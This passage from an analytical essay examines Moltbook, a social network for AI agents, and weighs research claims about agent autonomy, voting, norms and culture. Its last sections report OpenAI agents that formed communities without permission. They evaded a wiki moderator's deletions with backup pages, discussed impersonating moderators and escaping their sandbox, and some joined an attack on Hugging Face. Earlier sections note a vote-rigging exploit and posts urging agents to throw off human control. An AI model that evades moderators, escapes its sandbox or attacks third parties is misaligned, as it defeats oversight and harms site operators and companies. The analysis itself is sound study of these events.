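The owner then claims the agent by publishing a post on the social network X. This proves that someone who controls an X account has acknowledged the agent, which is the closest Moltbook came to making anyone answerable for it. But an X account may not be traceable to a person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. About 31 percent had no followers, and another 7 percent had the kind of handle that automated sign-ups produce. Some of these owners may rarely use X, but throwaway accounts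 would look the same.

In February the site added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that is easier for a language model than for a person. It sets a maths problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, and allows little time to answer. Passing it proves that a model was available when the post went up, but not that the model wrote the post, since a person can have a model solve the puzzle and then publish their own words. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the site's agent verification and used this to run large spam campaigns and to plant instructions for other agents in their posts.

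Even if all three checks had worked perfectly, one person could still have owned a thousand agents or written the posts for all of them.

### The database that gave away the keys

On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that the site had left its database open. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz examined it and obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the platform. He could also edit any post and read agents' private messages. Schlicht had said that he wrote none of the site's code and had an AI assistant build it.

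Exposing the keys was a failure of identity as well as security, because the key was all that connected an account to the agent behind it. For a few days, anyone who found the database could post under an agent's name and rewrite its earlier posts, powers similar to those of a LambdaMOO wizard. Meanwhile, the agent's memory and persona might still be intact on its owner's computer.

Moltbook went offline, fixed the security hole and reset every key. That kept out anyone holding an old key, but it couldn't establish who had written the earlier posts, including most of the ones that made the site famous, or whether somebody had changed them.

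### Eighty-eight agents per owner

The exposed data also showed that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. A few owners probably had far more. At the time, nothing limited how fast an owner could register agents, so a short script could create thousands. This is the simplest form of the Sybil problem, and it mattered because members voted on which posts to promote.

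Most of the 1.5 million seem to have done nothing. Li counted 22,020 agents that had posted or commented by 5 February, about 1.5 percent of those registered. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, found 175,886 agents that had posted by 14 April. The true figure is probably higher, because they estimate they captured fewer than a tenth of the posts on the busiest day. By 14 April, registrations had long passed two million, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

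On 6 June 2026 the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7 percent, were "human-verified". The label concerns the agent's owner and doesn't mean that anyone checked whether the agent writes its own posts. The 206,839 agents could also belong to far fewer people.

Some researchers accept the site's description of its members without verifying it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats Moltbook as having no human users, and Gautam and colleagues describe its posts as written exclusively by autonomous agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), however, acknowledges that its analysis did not confirm that every account was non-human.

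### Sorting accounts by their timing

Li's study is an attempt to find out from the outside. It ignores what an account wrote and looks at when it posted. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it should break the rhythm. Li measured this with

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

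An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of 1.3. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1.0 human-influenced. A revised version of *The Moltbook Illusion* covered four or five more days and required more posts from each account, which changed the results a good deal:

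| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts an account needed | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The revised version leaves out 82 percent of accounts because they posted too rarely. Summaries such as "only 15 percent were autonomous" therefore describe roughly the most active 18 percent of accounts.

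A bigger difficulty is that an agent can post irregularly without any help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and decides each time whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* on each visit, its coefficient will tend towards √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only when *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on two-thirds of its visits would score about 0.58 and lose the autonomous label because it decided for itself when to post.

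Skipped visits alone can't push the expected score above 1, but *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other things that can: replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent may contact the site, laptops that shut down, and owners who run out of paid usage. It concludes that regular posting can prove automation, but irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person. *Form Without Function* (2026) supports this. Of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts it examined, 99 had irregular timing when posts and comments were counted together. Yet the busiest account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person typing.

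People can also change when an agent acts without choosing what it writes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with OpenClaw agents, most apparently autonomous actions involved some human oversight, such as someone restarting a failed job or telling an agent to check its e-mail. The agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their operators had told them to act autonomously.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If an owner writes a persona to advertise a cryptocurrency, sets it to post every four hours and then leaves it alone, Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous. The method might detect whether a person triggered each post, but many readers will take "autonomous" to mean that the agent decided what to say.

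Other tests give very different results. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked for signs of a human daily schedule, such as very few posts overnight or a break of more than 12 hours, and flagged 8.8 percent of its sample as possibly human-controlled. Li's threshold of 1.0 flagged 20.1 percent of the same sample. Nobody has checked either test against accounts whose owners' involvement was known, so it's hard to say which is more accurate.

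### What the shutdown tested

Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the shutdown that followed the database exposure and lasted, by the study's count, 44 hours. The reset disabled every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which Li reasoned would affect human-operated and autonomous accounts differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concluded that the human-influenced accounts had returned first.

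The shutdown may have produced this result by itself. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of zero. If it posts for two days before a 44-hour gap and two days after it, the gap raises its coefficient to 1.4, and it counts as human-influenced. Li does not describe removing the outage from the calculation. Accounts that returned right after the shutdown would often have this gap in their record, while many others were active only before or only after it. A fairer comparison would remove the gap and then compare early returners with accounts that had also been active before the shutdown but came back later.

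Even a clean result would be ambiguous, because scheduled agents also needed their owners to reconnect them. The first accounts to return may have been those with the most attentive owners.

The revised version weakens the argument further by adding a second test with the opposite result. Measured over three-day windows, the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent around the shutdown to 47.9 percent just after the restart. Li attributes this to heartbeat agents needing no reconfiguration and resuming before the people did. That explanation contradicts both the reset of all keys and the claim that human-influenced accounts returned first, yet Li treats both test results as support for the method. Li also still compares 87.7 percent with the old overall figure of 36.9 percent, although the revised figure is 54.8 percent.

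The secondary evidence didn't hold up either. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional material, and Li presented this agreement as validation. In the revised version, irregularity was no longer related to content, and Li presented the signals' independence as informative.

Li's dates also have smaller problems. The shutdown is said to have run from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere Li gives the start date as 1 February, which would make it 44 hours. But Li also records 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is right. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

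### Four loud accounts and some short replies

The study's most solid finding is about those four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li had collected by 5 February, or 32 percent, almost all of them on that one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script.

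That is probably right. The revised version treats the variety of the comments as evidence against a single operator. But it also found that comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar as comments from the same account, as one would expect if they had a common source. The 32 percent, however, is a share of an early sample. By 10 February members had posted 3.86 million comments, and the four accounts' output would be about 3 percent of that total. In the revised collection, 39 percent of the comments had no author's name, so nobody can say how concentrated the rest were.

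Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another. The first version puts its half-life at 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, and the revised version gives 0.58 for threads that human-influenced accounts started and 0.72 for threads that autonomous accounts started. But Li measured word counts. In the human-influenced threads, opening posts averaged 119 words, replies 65, and replies to replies 16. This shows that replies are shorter than posts, as they are on most forums. A short reply can still show influence, for example when a long post urges agents to buy a token and one replies "Done". It's also odd to give a half-life of human influence for threads that had none. Measuring influence would require checking whether replies kept to the opening post's topic and did what it asked.

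### Where the famous posts came from

Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans, and reports that none came from a clearly autonomous account. In the paper's first version, Li could classify only four of the six authors. If only 15.3 percent of classifiable accounts were autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. The search also relied on keywords, and the first post it found on "consciousness" discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may not have started the later discussion of the theme. Li considers it too sophisticated for an agent, but language models easily write such posts.

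Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, provides better evidence of human involvement. Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Another theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", attracted a lot of attention, but Moltbook itself had supplied it. The file every agent installed included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today".

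None of this makes the whole site a hoax. Many posts probably came from agents that started on a timer, read what others had written and replied with nobody watching. But their owners had given them personalities and the site had suggested topics, so neither "human-directed" nor "autonomous" describes these posts well.

### Who answers for an agent

Moltbook revised its terms of service in March 2026, a few days after Meta bought the site. According to Digital Today, the new terms give agents no legal rights, make users fully responsible for what their agents do, and set a minimum age of 13. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as making users "solely responsible" for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

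Under such a rule, it doesn't matter who composed a post, so nobody has to study its timing. The rule also covers actions that were neither ordered nor accidental. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join sites such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening potential matches. He hadn't asked for that, but he had started the agent and could stop it.

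The rule still works only if someone can find the owner. After the purchase, owners reportedly had to accept the new terms and pass a human check before their agents could get new keys. Three months later, only 7 percent of registered agents counted as verified, though most of the others may be idle. If an agent causes harm and its only known owner is an X account with no followers, the owner is responsible under the terms, but they don't identify anyone who could pay for the damage. The terms would also need an exception for stolen keys. Under these terms, an owner in the site's first week could have become responsible for whatever a stranger posted with a stolen key.

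## Moltbook: norms, moderation and shared culture

Moltbook's agents often talked about governance. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted keywords for ten social themes in the first nine days of posts and comments, and governance came first with 99,952 mentions. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by thezvi, reports that the top-voted posts soon after the launch included at least two by self-declared rulers and several advertisements for cryptocurrencies.

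An agent that declared itself ruler gained no power to remove posts or members. That power belonged to Matt Schlicht and Clawd Clawderberg, the AI assistant that built the site for him, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Schlicht also had Clawderberg moderate the site. By early March the site had flagged 10 percent of posts and 1 percent of comments as spam, but the published data don't show whether Clawderberg, a simpler filter or a person made each decision.

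An AI moderator can weaken a community even if it applies rules the members wrote. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that volunteers who stop judging cases lose the knowledge they need to improve the rules, and that the rules then drift towards what the model can apply. Moltbook's members had no such knowledge to begin with, and Ruan points out that the site also had no institution that could turn its members' norms into binding rules.

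On 10 March 2026 Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook, a sale Schlicht could make without consulting the community's members. He and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and existing users could stay "temporarily", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. Meta's Vishal Shah said the founders had established a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", but he did not mention the members' debates or customs.

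### Rules delivered by heartbeat

Moltbook's owner could also change agents' routines, a power that LambdaMOO's wizards lacked. OpenClaw agents downloaded a checklist from the site at each visit and worked through it, so whoever edited the checklist could change what they did.

*Form Without Function* compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six important changes in the first five weeks. It measured activity in the seven days before and after most of these changes.

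| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community on an agent's first day | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
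| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post appears, and looser advice on whom to follow | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, which told agents not to post "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell by 48% |

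*Form Without Function* concludes that hard limits worked and soft guidance didn't. Its figures only partly support this. After the limits of 8 February, new agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, above the limit of three. Their comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit of 20, so something else must have kept them from commenting.

The likely cause is spam. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 posts on 9 February that contained code for mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook. These made up 96 percent of that day's posts. Publishing a line of this code was enough for an agent to claim units of a token called CLAW. Many of that week's new accounts were probably set up to claim tokens, so they had no reason to comment.

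The comment limit of 31 January had little force either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists two accounts that had each left more than 160,000 comments by 8 February. Yet posting halved when agents were told not to post without a reason, though this was only advice. *Form Without Function* elsewhere offers a better explanation, that agents do what is on the checklist and ignore what is in the reference files. Those files had recommended upvoting helpful posts and correcting wrong ones for weeks, with little result.

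Any single change is hard to quantify because the membership was turning over so quickly. But the larger shifts in the behavior of Moltbook's agents seem to have come from the owner's edits or from spammers, rather than from agreements among members. The data end on 9 March, so they don't cover the site under Meta, which soon introduced the terms of service that made owners responsible for their agents.

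### Ballots without restraint

Members' one formal power was to vote posts and comments up or down, which influenced what others saw. They almost never voted anything down. *Form Without Function* counted 19,340 downvotes and 3,156,630 upvotes on posts, so downvotes made up 0.6 percent of votes, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

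The upvotes may be unreliable. An agent called CircuitDreamer exposed a bug in the voting system in a post entitled "The Scoreboard is Fake". The report was useful, but it also showed readers how to cheat, because it included working code that sent 50 votes at once, before the site could register that the agent had already voted.

Somebody seems to have manipulated the voting on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues recorded 730,718 upvotes for the highest-scoring post, about 27 for every agent in their data. The next three posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, three of the accounts that *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes to a single operator. All four posts urged agents to free themselves from human control or made similar appeals.

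Zhang and colleagues infer that the site rewarded attacks, because posts containing them scored six times as high as other posts on average. But in their data, four posts received more than half of all the points that went to attacks. The average may therefore reflect rigged votes on those posts more than what agents liked.

### Warnings under risky posts

Two studies nevertheless claim that Moltbook's members policed one another in words. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents responded when another agent told them to do something. They gave each post a score:

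score = action words ÷ total words

The action words included "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to". Manik and Wang counted any post with a score above zero as action-inducing, which gave 7,173 posts, or 18.4 percent. They also sorted the comments by keyword, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

Action-inducing posts drew a larger share of these warnings than other posts. Manik and Wang call this selective social regulation. But agents endorsed posts more often than they warned about them, and most comments did neither.

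The 18.4 percent is the share of posts that contain action words, and not all of those posts give dangerous advice. "I use Claude to plan meals" would count. Similarly, a reply that says "it would be risky not to try this" would count as a warning. Subject matter could also explain the link between instructions and warnings. Posts that tell agents to run a command are often about security, so the replies will use words like "unsafe" even when they don't object to anything. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

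Even a sincere warning may come from an agent's instructions or training rather than a community norm. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* gives the rules for a persona called Sentinel, whose operators told it to treat other agents with caution and never to follow instructions in their posts. Developers also train models to warn people about unsafe commands. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook. If the models gave as many warnings there, they must have had the habit before they joined.

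Zhang and colleagues looked at a narrower group, replies to posts they had identified as attacks. Of these replies, 7.5 percent warned others or reported the post, and 4.9 percent complied with it. Another 17 percent treated it as an interesting philosophical question. Agents that debate whether to reject human control may not intend to do so, but their replies don't discourage other agents from doing it.

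### Complaints about token spam

The mbc-20 flood was a clearer case for Feng and colleagues because every token claim had the same recognisable format, so they could identify the offending posts without interpreting them. They selected 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found token claims in 47. They then looked for posts in ordinary language that discussed the claims, and used a language model to sort these into strong complaints, mild complaints and neutral remarks.

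Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing token claims, in 90 communities. About a third were complaints, 217 strong and 88 mild. One strong complaint was that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Of these communities, 30 had received token claims, and complaints appeared in 21 of them. Complaints also appeared in 30 of the 60 that had received none, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that agents enforced norms across community boundaries.

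These complaints are better evidence of a norm than the warnings, because the agents had noticed a particular practice and said it was wrong. But half of 60 is a misleadingly high figure, because a single complaint was enough for a community to count and the 60 exclude communities that never mentioned the subject. Of the 113 communities without token claims, about a quarter produced a complaint. Over the whole month, the site had roughly one such complaint for every 2,000 token claims.

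Complaints about the spam may also have spread between communities because agents read a common feed. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning the token code. An agent that saw the spam there could complain in whichever community it normally used, because it objected to what it had to read rather than to defend another community.

Feng and colleagues call these complaints enforcement, which is a loose use of the word. A sanction takes something from the offender, such as money, a vote or a place in the community. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, one agent's report could lead to another's removal. On Moltbook, a complaint had no effect on a token-claiming account unless its owner cared what agents thought. Disapproval can only change behaviour if the offender notices it, and a script that publishes the same line of code thousands of times probably doesn't read the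 replies.

Schlicht's site acted against cryptocurrency posts on 14 February. Perhaps the complaints persuaded him, as a petition might. Cryptocurrency's share of the general community fell to 15 percent, but rose to 53 percent after the changes of 25 February.

Feng and colleagues also looked for customs by grouping similar posts within each community. A language model classified 406 of 861 groups as showing a clear norm. Some of those groups consisted of token claims, which qualified because thousands of them shared an identical format. The analysis therefore counts the same spam as a norm in one part and a violation in the next. The grouping detects conventions at most, and it can't show whether agents copied a format from one another or a single owner programmed it into a hundred accounts.

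### Few agents came back

Disapproval works as a penalty only if the offender reads it. *Form Without Function* found that 91.4 percent of authors never commented on their own threads. Until about 1 March, the agents' checklist had no step for checking replies.

*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared exchanges on Moltbook with exchanges on Reddit. Challenged agents almost never returned to the conversation, but those that did often corrected themselves properly. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how people had set the agents up rather than to a lack of ability. This is plausible, but the evidence from March offers it little support. After the new checklist made answering replies the first priority, the share of threads that their authors took part in went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent over four days.

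Relationships were equally rare. Zhang and colleagues found that when one agent had commented on another, the other had commented back in only 4.1 percent of pairs. The share was 2.9 and 3.3 percent in later, larger samples, and 22 to 60 percent on the human platforms that *Form Without Function* uses for comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and 47.3 percent of communities went silent within an hour of their creation.

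These figures partly reflect how researchers collected the data. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four levels deep and took this as the limit of what agents could sustain. The site's data feed tended to omit nested replies, so *Form Without Function* collected some of the busiest threads again and found one 47 levels deep. Spam also lowers the reciprocity figure. A script that comments on everything creates thousands of one-way contacts, and two accounts wrote 18 percent of the comments in the sample that *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* used. The agents that weren't spamming may have been more sociable than the averages suggest, though Moltbook was still not a close-knit community.

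*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether interaction changed what agents wrote. It took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the high-scoring ones. They were no closer than they would have been if the scores had been shuffled at random. The paper also compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it made afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on.

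The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had found prominent hubs in the site's first days, but they changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged for others to name.

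Feng and colleagues seem to disagree, reporting that agents responded strongly to rewards and posted more after their most upvoted post. They counted an agent as responding if more than half of its posts came after its most upvoted one. But posts in the first week were much more likely to get attention than later ones, so an agent's most upvoted post will often have been an early one. Most of its posts would then come later even if the agent had never looked at its score.

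An agent could also learn a norm, such as to stop advertising or to credit its sources, while writing about the same subjects as before, and a comparison of meaning could miss this. But the lesson would last only if the agent saved it in its memory files or its owner wrote it there. Many agents also didn't stay long enough for teaching them to be worthwhile. *Form Without Function* reports that 92.7 percent of the agents that had acted at least five times had stopped by the end of the 40 days it covered.

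*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) is more positive. It analysed 19 million comments and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities, such as how activity and popularity are distributed. A forum that copies Reddit's design will reproduce some of these patterns whoever uses it, because a ranked feed draws the most attention to posts that are already popular.

### The lobster religion

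Crustafarianism was the most famous thing that Moltbook's agents appeared to have made together. It had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a theology in which consciousness is a kind of moulting. It also had something like an afterlife, because an agent's memory could survive in a backup of SOUL.md, the file that holds its personality. Zhang and colleagues classify it as organised religion and relate it to Émile Durkheim's view that groups create beliefs to give themselves shared meaning. They acknowledge, however, that the agents may just have been reproducing patterns from their training data.

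Its community was small, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers in a sample of 137,485 posts and 27,269 agents. It was still successful by Moltbook's standards, because the median community there had two posts.

Zhang and colleagues don't identify who wrote the tenets, and *The Moltbook Illusion* reports an inconclusive attempt to trace the religion to its first author. An agent may have invented it unaided, or an owner may have asked for a funny religion. A test of shared culture doesn't depend much on who invented it, because a human joke would still have become part of the agents' culture if they had taken it up and passed it on.

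It's harder to tell whether they did. OpenClaw's branding already featured lobsters, its earlier name, Moltbot, referred to moulting, and every OpenClaw agent had a SOUL.md file. Two agents that had never interacted could therefore easily have written similar scripture. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that he asked his own copy of Claude to take part and that its comments were much like all the others. This is good evidence that people hadn't faked the whole site, but it also shows that a newcomer could fit in without learning anything from the members.

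A better sign of shared culture would be a detail that an agent could hardly have guessed. Nothing in the software suggests the name Lorb, for instance. If agents in unrelated communities had begun to swear by Lorb, and newcomers were still doing so a month later, they must have picked it up from someone. Zhang and colleagues did not trace the name. Their data end on 5 February, eight days after the site opened, so the data can't show whether the religion lasted. They also describe Moltbook as a "stable society" from its fifth day onwards, which is early for that description.

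### Twenty-four agents agree on a letter

Under some conditions, agents can form a convention just by interacting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, showed this with a naming game. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' choices and the points, but didn't mention a wider group.

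At first the agents mostly picked different letters. Several letters were popular for a while, then one took over. Agents running on three of the four models agreed by round 15, while those running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

No agent was trying to produce this result. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a first match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a first failure. A letter that was slightly more common, even by chance, would therefore match more often, so its users would keep it and agents that had failed with the other letter would switch to it.

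One option sometimes had an advantage over the other. Llama 3.1 agents chose almost equally between Q and M in their first game, but by the third game 56 percent chose M. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. This preference helped determine what the whole population did, but testing a single agent before it had any history would have missed it.

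When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they always settled on A, because nearly all of them preferred it to begin with. A shared starting point can make agents appear to have reached an agreement. Similarly, every example post in Moltbook's instruction files went to the community called "general", and 63 percent of all posts ended up there, though much of that was token spam.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention. They added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. With language models, it ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a population of 48 running on Llama 3) to 67 percent (with Llama 2), depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned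 the weaker letter without any committed agents.

A low threshold would be worrying on a site where one owner can run many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7 percent of Moltbook's agents. In the largest operation they identified, 136 accounts published the same token claim 2,411 times. That many accounts would be more than enough to overturn a weak convention in some of the experiment's populations.

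But Moltbook lacked the conditions that made the experiment work. In the naming game, agents had to respond to each other, lost points when they disagreed and saw the result the next time they played. Moltbook's agents could ignore one another without penalty, and mostly did. The experiment also tested an easy kind of agreement, since no agent gained by holding out for a different letter. On Moltbook, an account that claimed tokens stood to gain by annoying everyone else, and the other members had no power to impose the penalty needed to stop it.

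## Two communities that OpenAI's agents formed without permission

Two groups of OpenAI's agents made their own places to talk to one another, without permission. Moltbook's agents were given such a place, but most of them ignored one another. Starting in May 2026, one of the OpenAI groups used a dormant German programming wiki. The other formed in July, during a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of its members joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

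These agents worked out whatever social organisation they had while trying to finish other tasks. Nobody had asked them to govern themselves, whereas the designers of the simulated towns and the constitutional assemblies had asked their agents to do so.

### Thousands of names on a quiet wiki

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that agents made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 names of their own choosing. Other counts range from the 15,000 or more edits that Reuters reported to the 18,000 messages in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). All of these counts come from one investigation by a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective.

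The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web and used the wiki to share answers. About half of their names suggested a link to OpenAI, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and one was "OpenAIResearcher". Another OpenAI agent would recognize such a name as a sign of its own kind, though anyone could have typed it. The 3,700 names don't establish the number of members, because one agent could use several names and several agents could pick the same one.

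After the first report appeared, volunteers found more sites by searching for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Simon found no record of leaders or a division of labour in the group, though three posts called it a "swarm". On the published evidence, its members pooled answers and did little else together.

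### A moderator works through the alphabet

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the start of the activity to 24 May. On 2 June a moderator began clearing the pages away. The agents' activity surged on 16 June, and on 19 June they were making backup copies. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents gave the copies names beginning with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. The posts stopped on 22 June. (Ars Technica puts the whole episode at six weeks and Fortune (2026) at about two months.)

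The moderator noticed enough to start deleting pages in early June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed until late August, when the researchers went looking.

Anyone may edit an open wiki, so posting there may not have looked like trespass. But moderators decide what stays on the wiki, and the moderator had deleted the pages. The agents treated that decision as an obstacle, and Ars Technica reported that some of their posts discussed impersonating moderators.

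Simon counts the backup pages as an emergent norm, and compares such customs to the hashtags that a crowd settles on during a crisis. A custom can be useful to a group and still violate its host's rules, and the moderator saw the backup pages as just more pages to delete.

The moderator was also poorly equipped to stop the agents. Blocking a username achieves little when an agent can easily create another, and the name "OpenAIResearcher" doesn't identify anyone a moderator could contact. Wikipedia has rules for bots, but DseWiki had about two edits a year and little reason to write any. The agents also didn't depend on DseWiki. A second article in Fortune (2026) reported traces of them on 12 more websites, from before and after the period covered by the original report.

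### Names taken from tasks

Much more is known about the July group. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

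OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep each agent isolated. The exercise designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

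The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. Agents with the same exercise often shared a number and added a letter, as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F seem to have done. An agent could therefore tell from the names who was working on its own problem. When a second agent with the founder's exercise arrived, it chose a name that would distinguish it from the founder. Wijk and colleagues print this name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove part of it.

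Wijk and colleagues weren't sure at first that a name always belonged to the same agent. After tracing messages back to the transcripts, they concluded that it usually did. An agent could still forget what it had written, because its working environment sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state. This erased its recent memory but left its messages in place. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending.

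On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as someone else after a mix-up over names and set off an unwanted response. Another agent worried that the culprit in a case like this might be malicious, since anyone could post under any name. About half an hour after the admission, CDA23, an agent coordinating many others that day, began signing its messages.

This kind of signature uses two linked keys. The agent keeps one secret and uses it to sign each message. It publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the holder of the secret key. A valid signature proves that today's CDA23 is the one that published the key, but not that it was the original owner of the name. If an impostor had published a key under that name first, its signatures would have passed the check too.

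By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23. One agent planned to sign only high-stakes approvals. Another considered verifying a signature but decided it looked genuine and acted on the message without checking.

### Mailboxes, holds and a precedent

Wijk and colleagues traced how the custom of keeping a personal mailbox spread among the agents. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent found the common list of messages too crowded and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the earlier attempt. It asked others to leave replies in its mailbox, which held 12 messages by 11 July, some of them its own. A different agent set up a mailbox about eight hours after the second. Within seven minutes, another agent had looked at this latest mailbox, described it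 in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. Unlike the interchangeable letters in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, a mailbox solved a real problem, which probably explains why agents both reinvented it and copied it.

To coordinate the use of shared resources, an agent could declare itself the owner of a file or tool, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or post VETO to object to a plan. One team had agreed that only its member B would maintain a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled an earlier case in which an agent had waited before acting, so it announced a countdown and invited objections. None came, and D replaced the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

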